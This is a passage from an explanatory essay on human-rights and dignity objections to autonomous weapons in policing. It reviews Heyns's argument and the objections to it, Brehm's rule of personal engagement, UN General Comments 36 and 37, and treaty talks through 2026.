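Weizmann names dignity among the rights that an autonomous police weapon would affect and quotes Germany and Switzerland on it, but she doesn't explain why such a weapon would violate dignity. Others had begun to explain this in May 2014, six months before her briefing appeared. That month, Heyns spoke to the diplomats in Geneva about autonomous weapons and human rights, and Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Shaking the Foundations*, a report by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty.

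Under Weizmann's tests, a good enough machine might lawfully shoot the prisoner on the fence if he were dangerous and there were no other way to stop him. If the dignity argument is right, the machine may not shoot him even where a guard lawfully could.

### The argument in steps

Two years later, Heyns turned his talk into an article, *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016). He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He used "fully autonomous" to mean without meaningful human control, that is, without more than nominal human involvement. He thought the case against these weapons was stronger in policing than in war, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and human rights law calls for more personal judgement about each use of force.

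Heyns did not object to automation as such. He wrote that a machine's autonomy can enhance a person's autonomy when the person keeps meaningful control. A rifle sight that warns an officer of a child behind the suspect would be an example. Heyns added that an officer with that much control should also meet a higher standard of responsibility.

Writers put the dignity argument in different ways, but it runs roughly like this:

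1. Every person has inherent worth, and nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A decision to kill someone respects that worth only if whoever makes it can grasp the value of the life and what its loss would mean.
3. A machine can't grasp either. It compares sensor readings with a profile.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person and fires, no human being is considering that person's life.
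5. Every killing by such a weapon therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if an officer could lawfully have fired the same shot.

The second step matters most because it makes dignity depend on how someone reaches the decision. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also by Docherty, states explicitly that the objection would remain even if the weapons never hit the wrong person.

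Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separated two questions, "can they do it" and "should they do it". On the first, he compared the machines with people in the same situation instead of with perfection, and imagined experts trying to tell from the results alone whether a human or a machine had chosen the targets. On the second, he would not allow machines full autonomy even if they clearly surpassed people and could save many lives. The article is about war, but he had already said that the case against full autonomy was stronger in policing.

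According to Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Heyns held that delegating the decision to kill to a machine also harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision. The target loses the chance to appeal to someone's humanity. The man on the fence can shout to a guard that he is coming down. Engineers could build a sentry system that recognises the shout, but on this view he would only be triggering a response.

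### Objections and replies

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sees strong reasons for banning autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is the best of them. Her article collects the main objections to the argument from dignity.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complained that opponents of these weapons use the word "dignity" too loosely, attaching it to the human species, stretching it to cover all of morality, or using it to express revulsion. He would apply it only to individuals, as a short set of minimum rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. He didn't accept that death by machine is demeaning in itself. In reply to the complaint about the species, Sharkey argues that each decision to leave a killing to a machine could violate the dignity of the person it kills. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why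 being shot by a robot is a greater indignity than being shot by an officer.

Birnbacher accepted that autonomous weapons could violate dignity through fear. If the weapons are unpredictable and bad at telling people apart, living under them could cause civilians mental pain comparable to torture. He excluded soldiers because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Residents of a street where an armed robot patrols have neither advantage, so his narrow argument suits policing better than war. But it also covers remote-controlled drones, and it would fail wherever residents felt safer with the robot.

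Adam Saxton objected that war generally compromises dignity, because commanders sacrifice people for military objectives, and that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon worse in this respect. His objection has little force against the dignity argument when it is applied to police weapons. Human rights law doesn't let officers sacrifice a bystander to catch a thief, so policing doesn't involve the general loss of dignity that Saxton sees in war.

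In a post on an ICRC blog, Ariadna Pop distinguished two meanings of dignity. Kant held that dignity rests on the ability to make one's own choices. In that sense, any force that interferes with those choices is a problem, whoever or whatever applies it. Dignity can also mean a high rank that everybody now shares, in which case being killed by a lesser thing might be an insult. Pop noted that campaigners don't make this second argument, and suggested leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

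Another problem is that police officers often miss the standard being set for machines. An officer who fires half a second after seeing a gun has probably not reflected on the value of a human life. Human Rights Watch replies that people can uphold the rights of others and can face the consequences when they don't, while machines can do neither. The second step above is therefore worded in terms of what the decision-maker *can* grasp. This weaker wording lets human officers meet the standard, but it offers the victim less, because someone shot by a panicking officer got no more consideration than someone shot by a robot.

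Heyns's argument is harder to accept if robots would wrongly kill fewer people than officers do. Suppose officers in some country wrongly kill thirty people a year and robots would wrongly kill ten. Heyns would still refuse the robots, and he admitted that this question "will haunt the debate". Sharkey reports two of his reasons, that nobody could be held accountable for the ten deaths and that the choice of targets would be arbitrary without human deliberation. A defender of the robots can answer that the twenty people they would spare also have dignity and a right to life. Anyone who accepts Heyns's conclusion has to accept that some of those twenty might die as a result.

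Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but so can other weapons and technologies. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article about war, gives nearly the opposite advice, to put dignity first because that objection is less open to "technological fixes". The concern about such fixes is serious. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch saw "little prospect" of a weapon that could defuse a standoff as a person could, but that is a forecast about AI, and a case that rests on it could fail in a few years. An argument from dignity avoids this problem, but it will persuade only people who already accept the second step.

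### Does it cover tear gas and rubber bullets?

Much of the dignity argument is about the gravity of taking a life, which rubber bullets usually don't do. But the rule against treating people as objects isn't limited to killing. Heyns framed his 2016 article around "bodily integrity", with the right to life as one example. In 2013 he had listed the ability to immobilise people as a possible benefit of robots. But a recommendation he co-wrote in 2016, which Reaching Critical Will quoted, would keep officers personally in control whenever they use advanced technology to deliver force, lethal or not.

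He also had a practical reason. Presenting a report to the UN General Assembly in October 2014, he warned that rubber bullets, tear gas and water cannon have killed people. Common Dreams (2014) reported his fear that police would point to the "less lethal" label and not check whether they were using more force than they needed. A machine designed to treat tear gas as harmless would have the same fault.

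The dignity argument against autonomous police weapons weakens as the harm gets smaller. Few people would think an automatic gate violates the dignity of the trespasser it shuts out. A launcher that gasses a crowd is closer to an autonomous rifle than to the gate, since it hurts people and may kill someone with asthma, but dignity alone doesn't show which weapons are unacceptable. For milder weapons, necessity and proportionality matter more.

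### Brehm's rule of personal engagement

In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, Maya Brehm (2017) reached a similar result with less philosophical argument. She distinguished force against a category of people from force against an individual. The law of war sometimes allows force against a category, which leaves some room for a machine that recognises members of the enemy's forces. Human rights law requires officials to "individuate" force, which means justifying it by the particular person's circumstances. Because of this duty and the procedural duties that go with it, she found the scope for using autonomous weapons lawfully under human rights law "extremely limited".

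Weizmann's rule for police was that, outside the fighting in an armed conflict, human agents must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged in every instance of force application". In combat, she accepted frequent, periodic control over each attack, provided that commanders limit the attack in space and time. In both settings, she wanted people to stay involved enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular case.

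Brehm's rule is stricter than Weizmann's conditional test. In the prison example, her test could allow the sentry system to shoot a prisoner on its list of dangerous men if it first warned him and waited, and nothing else could stop him. Under Brehm's rule the shot would still be unlawful, because no guard took part in the decision to shoot this particular man. The system relies on categories, such as being on the list or having crossed the last fence. A guard might notice that the prisoner's cell block is on fire, but the system would detect the fire only if its designers had planned for one.

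A machine that tracks a man's distance, speed and hands is responding to more than his membership of a group, and one can object that it is already judging him as an individual. But its designers chose in advance which facts about him would count, and Brehm's rule keeps a person there to consider the facts they left out.

A weapon that satisfied Brehm's rule would hardly be autonomous, so for police the rule is almost a ban. The rule is also an interpretation. Brehm acknowledged that, when she wrote, no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons and courts had rarely dealt with automated killing. She drew mostly on European Court of Human Rights cases on other subjects.

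### What the UN texts rule out

A year earlier, the UN experts Kiai and Heyns (2016) had proposed something close to Brehm's rule in *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the Rights to Freedom*, which covers how authorities should manage demonstrations. They recommended that where police use advanced technology, officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their next recommendation is broader: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited." Neither recommendation is limited to lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the UN reports of 2013 and 2014 had recommended only a moratorium.

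The Human Rights Committee came next. Its members are independent experts, unlike those of the Human Rights Council, which are governments. The Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its "general comments" carry authority with courts but don't bind states as a treaty does.

In General Comment 36 on the right to life, adopted in 2018, the Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said that states should not develop and deploy them, in war or peace, "unless it has been established" that using them would respect Article 6 and the rest of international law. The word "unless" makes this position conditional, though people sometimes cite it as a call for a ban. It has the same structure as Weizmann's "unless and until", but the Committee also mentions development.

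Another passage in General Comment 36 is more useful to opponents of autonomous weapons. The Committee explained that a killing can be arbitrary because of "inappropriateness, injustice, lack of predictability and due process of law", as well as because it is unnecessary or disproportionate. In 2013 no case law supported the claim that a machine's decision to kill is arbitrary in itself, and none does now. But this definition gives the claim some basis, since a killing by an unpredictable weapon that allows no appeal could be arbitrary even when the target is lawful.

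General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, contains an unconditional prohibition. Fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention once deployed "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

The Committee adopted a narrower prohibition than the one it first discussed. In November 2019, members agreed that systems able to deliver "lethal or less-lethal force" did not yet exist but that the text should still prohibit their use at assemblies (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment*, 2019). One member, Mr Zyberi, was unsure which weapons belonged in the category, according to the United Nations summary record. In June 2020 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, repeated the recommendation, which still covered both kinds of force. The final General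 Comment, adopted the next month, names only lethal force. A robot that autonomously fires tear gas at a march therefore falls outside the ban, though police would still have to show that the gas was necessary and proportionate.

The Committee's rule on assemblies also does not cover the prison fence case, because a prisoner escaping at night is not an assembly. The Committee's conditional position in General Comment 36 applies to both the prisoner and the hostage-taker.

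These documents are less independent of one another than they look. Heyns wrote the 2013 report, co-wrote the 2016 one, and then served as the Committee's rapporteur for General Comment 37. The other members agreed to that text, so it is properly the Committee's. But anyone who counts UN statements to show a growing consensus is partly counting Heyns's views more than once.

### Robots with a human at the controls

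None of this forbids remote-controlled police robots. Kiai and Heyns said that officers should use remotely controlled force only "with the greatest caution", and in the Committee's 2019 debate the state was treated as fully responsible for such force. In October 2014, Heyns had asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be considered lawful for police as readily as for soldiers. He worried about officers becoming less personally involved and about who would answer for mistakes.

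In the best-known police killing by robot, in Dallas in July 2016, police drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives up to a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated the charge. Officers chose the target and the moment, so the weapon was not autonomous and the dignity argument doesn't apply. The ordinary tests for lethal force still apply, including whether the gunman posed an imminent threat and whether the police could have waited.

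In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use officer-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests.

### Treaty talks from 2024 to 2026

Police use has received more attention since 2024. In April 2024, Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN expert on unlawful killings, reported on autonomous weapons. He called for a treaty banning those that target people, and asked states to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons at home. Amnesty International sent the UN Secretary-General a submission entirely about law enforcement. The Secretary-General, who wanted a binding treaty by 2026, published the views he had collected. Stop Killer Robots noted that they included the view that police use raises concerns of its own.

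Whether new rules on autonomous weapons would cover police use depends largely on where states negotiate them. Discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Brehm observed, concern only weapons as means of warfare. States amended the convention in 2001 to cover civil wars, but the amended text expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. States may give a new protocol a different scope. Unless they do, any protocol that follows from the expert group's September 2026 report would not apply to ordinary policing, however strict its rules.

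The General Assembly has no such limit, and Human Rights Watch (2024) favoured it partly because human rights law would receive more attention there. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations, which took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), prepared for the meeting, included a separate article on threats to human rights.

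Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had published *A Hazard to Human Rights* two weeks earlier. It covers life, dignity and remedies, as the 2014 report did, and adds peaceful assembly, discrimination and privacy. One of its examples is a researcher's test of an AI model that a weapon could use. A weapon relying on the model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because the model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction.

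Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies to peacetime policing as well as war. The treaty would require meaningful human control over every use of force, ban autonomous weapons that lack such control, and separately ban those that target people. The last ban matters most for policing because police would almost always use such weapons against people.

The separate ban also covers a case that a treaty requiring only "meaningful human control" might allow. The elements of such control that Human Rights Watch lists include an operator who understands the system and can intervene, and limits on the area, the hours and the types of target. A prison could claim to meet most of these with a sentry system that covers one fence between midnight and 5 a.m. The prison would have exercised its control in advance, but nobody would have decided to shoot the man on the fence. Brehm's rule excludes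 such a system, as does the requirement that officers personally control the release of force.

The UN Human Rights Council could address policing directly. In April 2014 Heyns urged it to stay engaged with autonomous weapons after the arms control talks began. The Council's Advisory Committee reported on new technologies and human rights in July 2025, but the report was about the military domain.
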